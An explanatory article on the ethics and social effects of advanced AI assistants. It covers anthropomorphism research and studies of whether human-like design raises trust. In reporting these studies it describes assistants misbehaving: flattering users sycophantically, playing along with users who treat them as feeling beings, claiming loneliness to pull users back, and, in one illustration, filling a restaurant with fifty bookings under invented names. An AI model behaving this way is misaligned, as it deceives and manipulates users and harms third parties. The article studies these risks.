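# Advanced AI assistants and society: human-like machines, human relationships and collective action

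## What is an advanced AI assistant, and what could a world with millions of them look like?

An advanced AI assistant is a computer system that takes requests in ordinary language, then plans and carries out the steps needed to fulfil them. A person might ask one to find a flight, reply to a landlord or plan a month of training for a race, and the system works out what to look up, which websites or programs to use and when to ask the person a question. The best-known products of this kind are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Both run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Developers then train these models further to hold a conversation and operate other software.

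Advanced AI assistants raise two sets of questions that older software mostly did not. The first is about how people relate to assistants that converse so fluently that people may respond to them as they would to a person. The second is about what happens once many people have assistants, which then compete for the same goods, deal with one another and affect people who never chose to use one. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) examined both in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind report of more than 200 pages that they presented as the first systematic treatment of the subject.

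### The definition and its parts

Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations.

An agent, in this sense, is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them by itself in pursuit of a goal. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for this evening. The assistant asks what cuisine, neighbourhood and time the user wants. It then checks the user's calendar for clashes, searches the web, offers some options and, once the user has picked one, fills in and submits the restaurant's booking form. The assistant chooses these steps itself, whereas a calculator or a translation program follows a fixed routine.

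Gabriel and colleagues do not claim that assistants have beliefs or desires, though they leave open that describing an assistant as if it had them may be a good way to predict its behaviour. They also deny that an assistant is merely an extension of the user's mind, like the notebook in a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a patient with Alzheimer's disease writes down what he would otherwise forget. A notebook may contain mistakes, but only an assistant can start on a course of action that its user would have stopped.

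The assistant receives instructions and asks about them in natural language, through text, speech or Braille. The software that steers a self-driving car also assists its passengers, but it falls outside the definition because it accepts only a narrow range of inputs. In practice, Gabriel and colleagues expect only systems that run on large language models to have the command of language they have in mind.

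When an assistant acts for a user, the user sets the goals and the assistant chooses among the means. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is usually called the principal. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a delegate claims no new right and only exercises one that the principal already holds. The user and the principal are usually the same person, but not always. A family or a small business may share one assistant, and a shop's customer-service assistant helps whoever opens the app. In the shop's case the customer is the user, but the company that installed the system has at least as good a claim to be the principal.

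The reference to expectations means that an assistant should avoid methods that would surprise its user, or check with the user first, even where the instruction permits them. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who co-wrote the report, gave an example to Justin Hendrix in *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants* (2024). Someone asks for a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant reserves a table, then fills the rest of the room with fifty reservations under invented names. The couple get their quiet evening, but they would probably never have imagined the method, let alone approved it.

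Gabriel and colleagues define assistants by what their developers intend them to do, so an assistant that malfunctions is still an assistant. In the same way, a shop employee is a sales assistant because of the duties of the job, however badly he performs them. The definition also includes no moral test, so a system need not be good for its user to qualify. The researchers chose this definition because ordinary usage of "AI assistant" had not settled and they wanted a term precise enough for ethical and political argument. The drawback is that the same underlying program may count as an assistant in one product and as something else in another, which blurs the line between assistants and related technologies.

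### Older and neighbouring products

Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa have been on the market for more than a decade, and both began as bundles of narrow tools. One component converts speech to text, another matches the request to an intention on a list, and the program then runs the corresponding routine. A request that matches nothing on the list fails. A language model works without such a list, and it can use other software, such as a calendar or a banking app, for tasks it cannot do alone.

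AI companions are systems that companies design, or people use, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. They differ from assistants in purpose, though the underlying technology may be identical. Gabriel and colleagues count companionship among the possible roles of a general assistant, and some people turn to general-purpose products for emotional support.

A search engine retrieves existing pages, while an assistant can write an explanation for one reader. Gabriel and colleagues imagined someone who wants to learn string theory and receives an introduction suited to what they already know, instead of having to search for a good one. People now use assistants for much of what they once typed into a search box, though nobody has measured the shift well. In autumn 2026 Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer work on ChatGPT, put its volume of search-like queries at about a fifth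 of Google's. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI counted every question that triggers a web search and did not give a source for the Google figure. The analytics firm Ahrefs had earlier estimated about 12 percent from mid-2025 data. Google plans to bring agents into its search engine (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), so the two kinds of product are converging.

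### The 2024 report and its two futures

Fifty-seven people wrote the DeepMind report, led by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling. Most worked at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google. The others came from universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh, Delft and University College London, and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown. In an April 2024 blog post, also called *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini described the report as one of DeepMind's largest exercises in ethical foresight.

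The report is an exercise in foresight and contains no experiment of its own on what assistants do to people. Groups of specialists each took a topic, such as privacy, cooperation or economic impact, and used existing research on the technology, its users and the institutions around it to reason about what might follow. Outside experts commented on the drafts. Gabriel and colleagues call this "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They argue that it is needed because the first advanced assistants had appeared only in the second half of 2023, so there was little direct evidence to study, and by the time good evidence arrived it would probably be too late to change the technology's course.

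A foresight exercise like this can establish that a mechanism is plausible, or that nobody has an answer to some question, but not how often a harm occurs or how large it is. Nor can it settle which of two opposing effects is larger, as when an assistant saves someone time but also makes them dependent on it. Gabriel and colleagues conceded much of this. They expected to have missed some risks, suspected that their team of experts had blind spots, and called for experiments and the involvement of affected groups to test their conjectures.

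Their employer matters too. Hendrix notes that a few weeks after publication, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai told the company's annual developer event that assistants were core to its vision. The report is hardly promotional, and its list of risks includes assistants that favour the developer at the user's expense. But people at a company that has already decided to build something are more likely to ask how to build it well than whether to build it.

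Gabriel and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In the better one, assistants give practical help, creative stimulation and, within limits, emotional support. They plan people's days, tutor them, help them do research and help them reach compromises they could not have found alone. The worse world is one of "heightened dependence on technology, loneliness and disorientation". People with assistants can do things that others cannot, and existing inequalities deepen.

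The same properties of assistants lead to both worlds. Fluent conversation makes an assistant easy to use and easy to become attached to, and the more tasks people hand over, the more time they save and the harder it becomes to stop. The authors don't say how likely either world is, but they say the outcome depends largely on choices by developers, governments and the public. Both could also happen at once. For example, an assistant that tutors one child patiently may put a child without one further behind.

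### How much of that world exists in late 2026

The number of users has grown quickly. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the weekly user figures OpenAI has published for ChatGPT in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). They rose from 100 million in November 2023, the last figure before the DeepMind report came out, to 400 million in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. Pichai said with Google's third-quarter results that its Gemini app had reached one billion users, the Associated Press reported in *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Rijo specifies that these are monthly users and that the app gained 350 million in a year.

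These figures are the companies' own counts of their users. OpenAI counts by the week and Google by the month, so the totals don't show which has more users, and adding them would double-count anyone who uses both products. A larger problem is that the counts include uses that may not fit the definition of an advanced assistant. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a paragraph is a weekly user, even though the system has carried out no sequence of actions for them. Gabriel and colleagues were ambiguous on this point in 2024, listing Google's Gemini models among the earliest advanced assistants in one chapter and classifying Gemini and ChatGPT as "dialogue agents", whose purpose is to converse, in another.

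Use by firms is harder to measure from company disclosures. OpenAI reported more than 9 million paying business users in February 2026, alongside more than 50 million individual subscribers. The business figure counts people rather than companies, so it can't be used to calculate the share of firms that use AI assistants. In December OpenAI gave only a combined total of more than 100 million paying customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, also without separating businesses from individuals.

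In September 2026, OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which match the definition more closely. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which draws on Business Insider's account of an OpenAI briefing on 2 December, a dot runs all the time and acts without a prompt. It monitors the email and calendars its user has connected and points out changes the user may have missed. It browses websites on its own remote computer and, with permission, signs in to the user's accounts. It can also pay for purchases, though the user must confirm every payment and the payment service is open only to some subscribers in the United States. Sostav, a Russian trade publication, adds in *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) that dots prepare documents, write software and track prices.

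In 2024 Gabriel and colleagues described four forms that assistants might take, and dots let us check how far each has come. The first two, a "thought assistant" that gathers and explains information and a "creative assistant" that drafts and suggests ideas, are now ordinary uses of a chatbot. The third, a personal assistant, would book laboratory time for a scientist, write to possible collaborators and make the payments. Much of that now exists, though the user still controls the payments. The fourth would learn a person's long-term goals and look for ways to advance them, for instance by suggesting routes to someone who wants to run longer distances. A program that spots a calendar clash is a small step in that direction.

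Far fewer people also have access to dots than use ChatGPT. OpenAI offers them on its Plus, Pro, business and enterprise plans and has not said whether people without a subscription will get them. At most, then, the 100 million paying customers can have one, about one for every twelve weekly users, and having access to an agent does not mean giving it work. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) does report, again from OpenAI's own data, that individuals use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time.

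Pattison and colleagues argue that agents became capable of many everyday web tasks in late 2025 and that websites are now the main obstacle. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service. The head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experiment with agents that operate a logged-in browser. A federal court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, and Pattison and colleagues see a standard forming there under which an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. The blocking is publicly documented, but Pattison and colleagues advocate for agent access and one of them works at an AI company, so they may underestimate the remaining technical difficulty.

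Negotiation is the clearest example of something people expect AI assistants to do but cannot yet show them doing at scale. Pattison and colleagues write that agents "should soon be able" to search, negotiate and transact for their principals, and that these agents might haggle over terms or challenge unfair charges. They cite no measured case of consumers whose assistants routinely bargain for them.

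### One user, many users and everyone else

The restaurant booking is a simple example of where the effects of assistants arise. A single user will first care whether the assistant books the right table. Over months, it also matters how far the user comes to trust the assistant, whether they grow attached to it, and what they stop doing for themselves.

When many people use assistants, effects appear that no individual intended. Gabriel and Manzini describe thousands of assistants that try to book the same service at the same moment and perhaps crash the booking system, so that nobody gets a booking even though each assistant did what its user asked. The assistants could instead coordinate with one another and with the service to spread the bookings in a way that suits more people.

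AI assistants can harm people who have never used one. In Vallor's example, the restaurant owner loses an evening's income and diners find the room full.

Tests at one of these levels reveal little about the others. Gabriel and colleagues found in 2024 that developers mostly tested the model on its own. They also found that studies of people using assistants were possible but not routine, because they take time, money and volunteers, and that adequate tests did not exist for several social effects. An engineer who checked the booking assistant one request at a time would find no fault, because the crash comes from thousands of correct requests in the same minute.

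## Why do people treat a fluent machine as if it were a person?

An assistant's effect on a user depends partly on what the user takes it to be. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human, and people anthropomorphised conversational programs long before large language models existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords, swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and put the result into a stock phrase. If a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA might ask whether coming here would help her not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, tried it and after a few exchanges asked him to leave the room.

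She knew that she was typing to a program, so a mistake about what ELIZA was cannot explain her reaction.

### Three sources of anthropomorphism

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to predict when people anthropomorphise, and in *On seeing human* (2007) they traced the tendency to three causes.

One reason is that knowledge about people comes to mind before any other kind. Everyone has a lifetime's experience of being human and none of being a dog or a computer. Faced with something unfamiliar, people start from what they know about humans and correct it later if they learn enough. Even a small resemblance to a person can call up that knowledge. The Chicago Booth article *are you looking at me*, about Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples. Fluent conversation is a much larger resemblance, since until a few years ago only people could hold one.

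People also want to explain and predict what the things around them do, and a wish or a mood makes a convenient explanation. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested this in five studies and found that people anthropomorphised more when something seemed unpredictable. An assistant can seem unpredictable because it may answer the same question differently on different days, and few users know why. The researchers also found that thinking about objects in this way activated the brain regions people use to work out what others are thinking. Epley, one of the researchers, takes this as evidence that seeing a mind in a machine may be more than a figure of speech. But people could use the same brain regions to think about machines and humans and still know the difference.

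The third cause is the desire for company. In a 2013 experiment, Eyssel and Reich made some participants more aware of their own loneliness, and those participants judged vaguely humanoid robots to be more human-like than the others did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites a similar correlation for chatbots.

All three causes vary from person to person, so the theory predicts that the same assistant will seem like a tool to one user and like a person to another. The theory predates language models, however, and does not estimate how much each cause contributes when the machine can talk.

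### Polite to a computer

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested whether people would follow social rules with a machine that gave them almost no reason to. Their best-known experiment, published in 1994, relied on people's polite habit of judging a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks for their opinion than when a stranger does.

Thirty undergraduates, all daily computer users, worked with a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and then praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated its performance on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it 5.6 on average, compared with 4.5 for those in the other room. The computer had no face or voice, and its messages used "this computer" instead of "I".

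Participants in these studies insisted they had not been polite to a machine. Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves concluded that people respond socially without thinking, because human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures behaved socially. They called this theory "computers are social actors" and distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief that requires effort. On this account, Weizenbaum's secretary could respond to ELIZA as if it were listening without believing that it was.

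The politeness result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar argues that the effect depends on novelty. Students in the early 1990s had hardly ever seen a computer behave socially, whereas students today have grown up with computers that do. If so, chatbots will also lose their effect once people get used to them.

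The original effect may also have been smaller than it looked, because ten students per group is a very small sample and experiments of that size often produce differences that don't recur. A single replication can't show whether the response faded or was never that large. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers share data, in which case the participants might have been polite in both rooms.

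If novelty drives the response, people who use AI a lot should anthropomorphise it less. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, questioned 1,100 people in ten countries after a short chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o and found no significant difference in anthropomorphism between heavier and lighter users of AI. This counts somewhat against Heyselaar's prediction, though the heavy users may be people who took to chatbots from the start. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts the failed replication but argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots because they are newer than desktop computers and give richer social signals.

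Other researchers have revised the theory. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a stronger CASA*, argue that people may develop habits specific to machines instead of reusing the ones they have with each other. For instance, someone might thank a voice assistant and then cut it off mid-sentence, which they would not do to a friend. Lombard and Xu, in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, distinguish primary from secondary cues and accept that anthropomorphism is sometimes mindless and sometimes deliberate. In these versions, people's responses depend a lot on what the machine presents to them.

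### The cues and where they come from

An anthropomorphic cue is a feature of a system that prompts anthropomorphism. Gabriel and colleagues sort the cues in present-day systems into three groups.

A system can talk about itself as a person would. It may say "I", state opinions, express feelings or wishes, claim to be human, or mention a past, a body or membership of a human group. For example, a chatbot might claim to have lived in Shanghai when it was younger.

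A chatbot can also talk about its relationship to the user, by professing affection or friendship, pointing out similarities, recalling what the user told it earlier or claiming to need the user. It might say that it feels lonely when the user is away. Some cues of this kind can be true. A product that stores past conversations can correctly recall that its user likes a certain band, but a language model's claim to have grown up in Shanghai would be false.

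The last group covers appearance and voice, including names, faces, avatars and movement. Amazon gave Alexa a woman's name, and the companion app Replika lets users customise an avatar with human features. Chérif and Lemoine found in 2019 that people had a stronger impression of social presence when a voice assistant sounded realistic than when it sounded synthetic.

Designers add most of the third group on purpose. They pick the name, record or generate the voice, and decide whether to show the three dots that appear when a friend is typing while the system prepares its reply. The first two groups come largely from training text, in which people write about their childhoods and feelings. Gros and colleagues (2022) found that about a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training data contain statements that would be anthropomorphic if a machine made them, such as saying that it had cried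 at a film. A program that learns to predict the next word in such text learns to produce these statements too.

Developers train most general-purpose assistants to deny being human or sentient. They also train them to be helpful and harmless, which may unintentionally make them warmer. Some researchers, however, want models to be more human-like. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a model plays fictional characters in 100 conversations and another model scores how human-like the dialogue is.

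Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the effect of human-like cues in a second study with 2,400 people in six countries, all of whom knew they were talking to an AI system. Each participant talked to one of four chatbots. One had a human icon, a name such as Alex, an informal style and a varying reply speed. Another was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. A third combined all of these features, and a fourth was plain and factual. Participants rated the combined version 0.39 points more human-like than the plain one on a five-point scale, and each set of features alone added about half as much. The combined effect was clear in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, and the combined version did not raise trust everywhere.

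That is a modest gain from quite a lot of design work. In the first study, the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to pretend to be human or claim human characteristics, and 68 percent of participants still rated it somewhat or completely human-like. Much of the impression seems to come from fluent conversation, which a developer can't remove because the product depends on it.

### Human-like behaviour over several turns

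*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, an automated test that counts how often a system produces human-like cues. It covers 14 behaviours, including expressing emotions, claiming a body, mentioning a personal history and validating the user's feelings.

The researchers instructed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to play an ordinary user in 960 conversations with each of four assistants from mid-2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each conversation ran for five turns of one message and one reply. Three judge models from different developers then checked every reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if two of the three detected it. The researchers measured the remaining behaviour, the use of first-person pronouns, by counting words.

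The four assistants behaved similarly. Their most common human-like behaviour was building a relationship with the user, mainly through empathy and validation, followed by saying "I". Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most human-like behaviour. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening reply, so a test limited to one question and one answer would miss those instances.

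Human-like replies also tended to follow one another, especially when the system had claimed feelings or a body. This is probably because a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier claims.

Counts like these matter only if the behaviours change how people see the system. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 1,101 people to chat for 10 to 20 minutes with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they had instructed to show either many of the behaviours or few. On average, the first group rated its human-likeness 4 out of 5 and the second group 3.25. The experiment varied all the behaviours together, so it can't show which of them made the difference. *CompanionSim* (2026) could help, since it supplies simulated chats built around single behaviours, such as mentioning a sister or calling the user "my darling". *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the AnthroBench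 judging method to replies from human supporters as well as models, so the two can be compared.

AnthroBench's opening messages invited human-like replies, such as by asking what the assistant had most enjoyed as a child, but the researchers kept the conversations non-adversarial. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps pushing. They had Claude Sonnet 4 play one of four characters, including a 58-year-old widower named Ray, for up to 12 turns. In some conversations the character gradually came to treat the assistant as a being with feelings and a continuing life, while in control conversations it did not. The assistants were eight models that were free to consumers in April 2026. Judge models scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the user's view.

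The average score for accepting human attributions across all conversations ranged from 0.05 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.83 for an older fast version of xAI's Grok. In one reply that scored a 3, Gemini 3 Flash assured Ray that he was never "gone" from its perspective.

Claude Sonnet 4 both played the user and served as the main judge, and it gave Anthropic's two models the lowest scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same conversations separately and ranked the eight models in nearly the same order, which makes favoritism a less likely explanation. The size of the differences depended on the judge. On a score that combines several kinds of reinforcement, the highest model scored about seven times the lowest with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge and 2.4 times with GPT-5.2. Singh and colleagues therefore stand by the ranking but not the size of the differences.

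The ranking also gives some evidence of where human-like behaviour comes from. Models from the same company scored close together whatever their size, while scores differed widely between companies. Singh and colleagues conclude that the later stages of training matter more than scale. Two models from each of four companies is a small sample, and companies may also differ in the text they train on. Still, all eight models learned from human writing, and some accepted human attributions far more readily than others, so developers evidently have some control over this behaviour.

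Neither test involved anything like long-term use. Fabes and colleagues point out that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so it behaves differently in the 500th conversation than in the tenth.

### How many people think chatbots are conscious?

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as the capacity to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view, including pleasure and pain, and asked how likely it was that any AI system already had it. The median answer was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent among the researchers. The averages were higher, at about 16 and 12 percent, because a minority thought it much more likely. For 2034, the medians were 30 and 25 percent.

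Schimmelpfennig and colleagues got very different results. After a chat of about four minutes, 75 percent of their 1,100 participants placed the chatbot on the "conscious" side of a five-point scale, and 78 percent rated it empathetic. These people came from ten countries and were judging a system they had just used, so the two surveys are not directly comparable. Ratings of human-likeness averaged 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Japan's place in the lower group does not fit well with the common idea that its religious traditions, which attribute spirit to objects, make people there more likely to anthropomorphise machines.

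But differences between countries can hardly explain a gap between 5 and 75 percent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked participants to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, roughly a quarter mentioned its grasp of their perspective, and 22.5 percent mentioned its speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. Many who ticked "conscious" probably meant that the chatbot seemed alert and responsive, and had no theory about its inner life. The second study is consistent with this reading, since its more human-like designs did not change ratings of consciousness.

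A low threshold for attributing consciousness also inflates the share of people who attribute it to machines. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the public as increasingly ready to attribute consciousness to current technology. The review cites 2023 research in which most users were willing to grant at least some consciousness to the language model GPT-3, and also to a robot vacuum cleaner.

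*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) also points out that people can say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. Others may never call it conscious but imply that it is by saying it cares about them. Surveys record what people say, so they may not detect when someone is speaking loosely, or when someone who would deny the belief regularly acts on it.

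How human a chatbot seems to its users also varies by product. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared ChatGPT users with Replika users and found that the Replika users rated their chatbot about 1.1 standard deviations higher on sentience, a large difference, and about 0.6 higher on personhood. A companion app that expresses affection may lead people to think it has feelings, or it may attract people who already found that idea plausible. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

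## Should AI assistants be built to seem human?

Fluent conversation makes an assistant seem somewhat human whatever its developers do, but they decide whether it has a human name and face, professes affection or claims to have had a childhood. Gabriel and colleagues think developers should weigh the benefits of each such feature against the likelihood and severity of harm to users. People disagree about what those harms and benefits are. Some also object that a machine that seems to have feelings deceives its users, even if it does them no other harm.

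### How human-like cues could lead to harm

Gabriel and colleagues do not regard anthropomorphism as harmful in itself, but they argue that human-like cues expose users to harm by leading them to trust an assistant and grow attached to it. Trust is no problem when it matches what the system can do. For example, someone who has checked an assistant's train times against the timetable for months has good reason to rely on them. Gabriel and colleagues worry about trust that comes from a feeling of closeness, because a friendly manner is no evidence that the train times are right.

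Assistants that seem human are likely to lead people to reveal too much. Some users of companion apps say they felt compelled to share things they would normally tell only a partner or close friend, and a sympathetic reply can draw out more. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), the same happens with health information. Polite, validating replies resemble a doctor's attentive listening, and some users respond as if they were in a private consultation. But doctors have a duty of confidentiality, whereas the company behind a chatbot may store the conversation or train future models on it.

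Attachment may also give an assistant too much influence. A user who is fond of one might adopt its opinions or leave decisions to it, and Gabriel and colleagues argue that this weakens the user's autonomy even if nobody at the company meant to steer them. An assistant would also be a capable tool for steering users deliberately. Peter, Riemer and West (2025), in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, cite growing evidence that recent language models often surpass people at persuasive and empathetic writing and can infer a user's traits from text.

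Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when one shouldn't. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies human-like language as the most basic feature of language models that encourages over-reliance. Follow-up questions and a helpful tone make a system seem more competent, and a model can state an invented fact as confidently as a true one. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* argues that in education, a human-like chatbot may help students remember material but also makes its mistakes harder to notice. Researchers don't yet know whether emotional attachment also makes people rely on a model for ordinary tasks.

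High expectations also make failures hurt more. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites experiments in which emotional language and the word "I" made a system's replies seem more credible and less risky. When such a system fails, users can become angrier than they would with a plainer one. People who think of a chatbot as a friend or partner may feel betrayed. After Replika's developer introduced safety measures that made its companions cold and dismissive, some users said they were heartbroken and compared the change to losing a loved one.

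Finally, users may feel guilty towards the assistant. A chatbot that claims to be lonely when its user is away gives the user a reason to return other than their own needs. Gabriel and colleagues fear that some people will keep checking on a companion at the expense of the rest of their lives. Developers could remove the claims of loneliness, but this probably wouldn't eliminate the guilt entirely. Some owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that expresses no feelings, have done the cleaning themselves to let it rest.

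Much of the evidence for these pathways comes from interviews with people who had already chosen a companion app. Interviews can show that someone felt compelled to confide in a chatbot, but not how many users feel that way or whether the human-like cues caused it. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues accept in *All Too Human?*, a Google DeepMind paper on the same risks, that the effects of human-like AI are often benign.

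### Three long-range fears

Gabriel and colleagues also consider what might happen if human-like assistants became as common as smartphones. They call these scenarios speculative and say hypothetical risks cannot guide development on their own, but they think caution requires taking them seriously.

One fear is that people will come to prefer assistants to one another. An assistant is always available, doesn't judge and can suit its user's tastes, while friends are busy and have needs of their own. If enough people chose assistants over friends, ties between people would weaken. People might also start to treat friends the way they treat assistants.

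Another fear is that people will become isolated in their beliefs. An assistant that has learned its user's opinions might say only what the user likes to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. After years of this, people might stop trying to understand anyone who disagrees with them. Social media recommendation systems have prompted the same worry, but Gabriel and colleagues suspect that a human-like assistant would be more convincing because it takes part in the conversation.

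They also worry that relationships with machines will leave people unfulfilled, because people need others who care about them in return and an assistant can only imitate that. This fear and the first could both come true, though they seem to conflict, since people who found assistants unsatisfying could go back to their friends. That could happen if chatting with an assistant is easier on any given evening and people notice the loss only after years, when their friends may have stopped calling.

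The fear about beliefs depends least on human-like design, because a plain chatbot can flatter its user just as well. Researchers have begun to test it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to behave considerately in a conflict and, with repeated use, affected their satisfaction with their social lives. These experiments measured individuals over short periods, so they show how the scenarios might begin but provide little evidence about a whole society.

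### The case for human-like assistants

*Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review of research on AI fitness coaching, suggests that people find it more intuitive and reassuring to think of a chatbot in human terms than to think about computations they can't inspect. Human terms can be useful even when they are inaccurate. For example, a user who decides that the assistant "misunderstood" will probably rephrase the question, which often works.

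Speech also makes assistants accessible to people who can't see a screen or use a keyboard, and convenient for anyone whose hands are full. However, an assistant can understand speech and answer aloud without having a personality or claiming to be anyone's friend. Accessibility and ease of use come mostly from natural language, so developers could drop the professed feelings and invented memories and lose little.

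Comfort is harder to separate from human-like design, because a sympathetic reply itself makes an assistant seem human. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources up to January 2026, found the strongest evidence of benefit for therapeutic chatbots, which reduced symptoms in the short term in some settings. Evidence that companion chatbots provide lasting relief from loneliness was still emerging. *Tool or Companion?* argues that simulated empathy is one-sided, because the user confides in a system that is neither vulnerable nor accountable. That one-sidedness may appeal to some people. Someone ashamed of a gambling debt might find it easier to tell a machine because it won't think less of them.

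Persuasion has good uses too. The Conversation's *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* gives the examples of arguing people out of conspiracy theories and encouraging them to donate. But critics worry about this same ability, and whether it does good depends on who chooses the cause.

The last argument is that users should decide for themselves. OpenAI already lets people give ChatGPT a personality, and in the ten-country survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 76 percent wanted a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. It is unclear what they wanted, since they judged human-likeness mainly by how the conversation went. Many may have wanted a better conversation but not a chatbot that says it loves them. A person may also freely choose a human-like assistant and later find it hard to give up.

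### Does human-like design increase trust?

Critics and companies both tend to assume that people trust and use an assistant more when it is more human-like. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, with 400 people each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They compared a plain chatbot with a warm, informal one that had a human name and seemed modestly more human-like.

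To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and asked how many to send to the chatbot. They tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. A participant who sent all 100 points and got back half of the resulting 300 would finish with 150, but the chatbot could also keep everything.

Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect. Self-reported trust did not rise overall either. The researchers think this is because the human-like version did not seem more competent or intelligent, and people trust a system when they think it can help them and shares their goals.

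Engagement did increase, by 0.25 standard deviations. People wrote more to the human-like chatbot, which also wrote more to them, so each may have prompted the other to write more.

In Brazil, human-like design made people more engaged, more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, the version with a human name, icon and informal style but no added warmth made people less willing to use it again and less likely to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it less. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be more sensitive to inauthentic behaviour because they are more familiar with human-like machines.

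These differences are less certain than the overall result. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, too few to detect small effects. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three human-like versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those would look significant by chance even if human-like design had no effect. The researchers state in the abstract that human-like design increased anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled, but their country-by-country results don't fully support this.

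The money game also tests an unusual kind of trust. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so they had good reason to be careful however friendly it seemed. People could withhold money from a self-interested partner and still believe its medical advice or tell it their secrets. The text conversations covered everyday topics such as food and lasted only a few minutes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who all worked at Google at the time of the study, acknowledge that the results may not extend to voice, to long-term use or to people seeking help in a crisis.

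Every version also ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so the experiment compared a fairly human-like chatbot with a slightly more human-like one. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range. It analysed the responses of 115 mostly student-age people in Los Angeles, about half of whom had talked to versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 that differed in warmth and competence.

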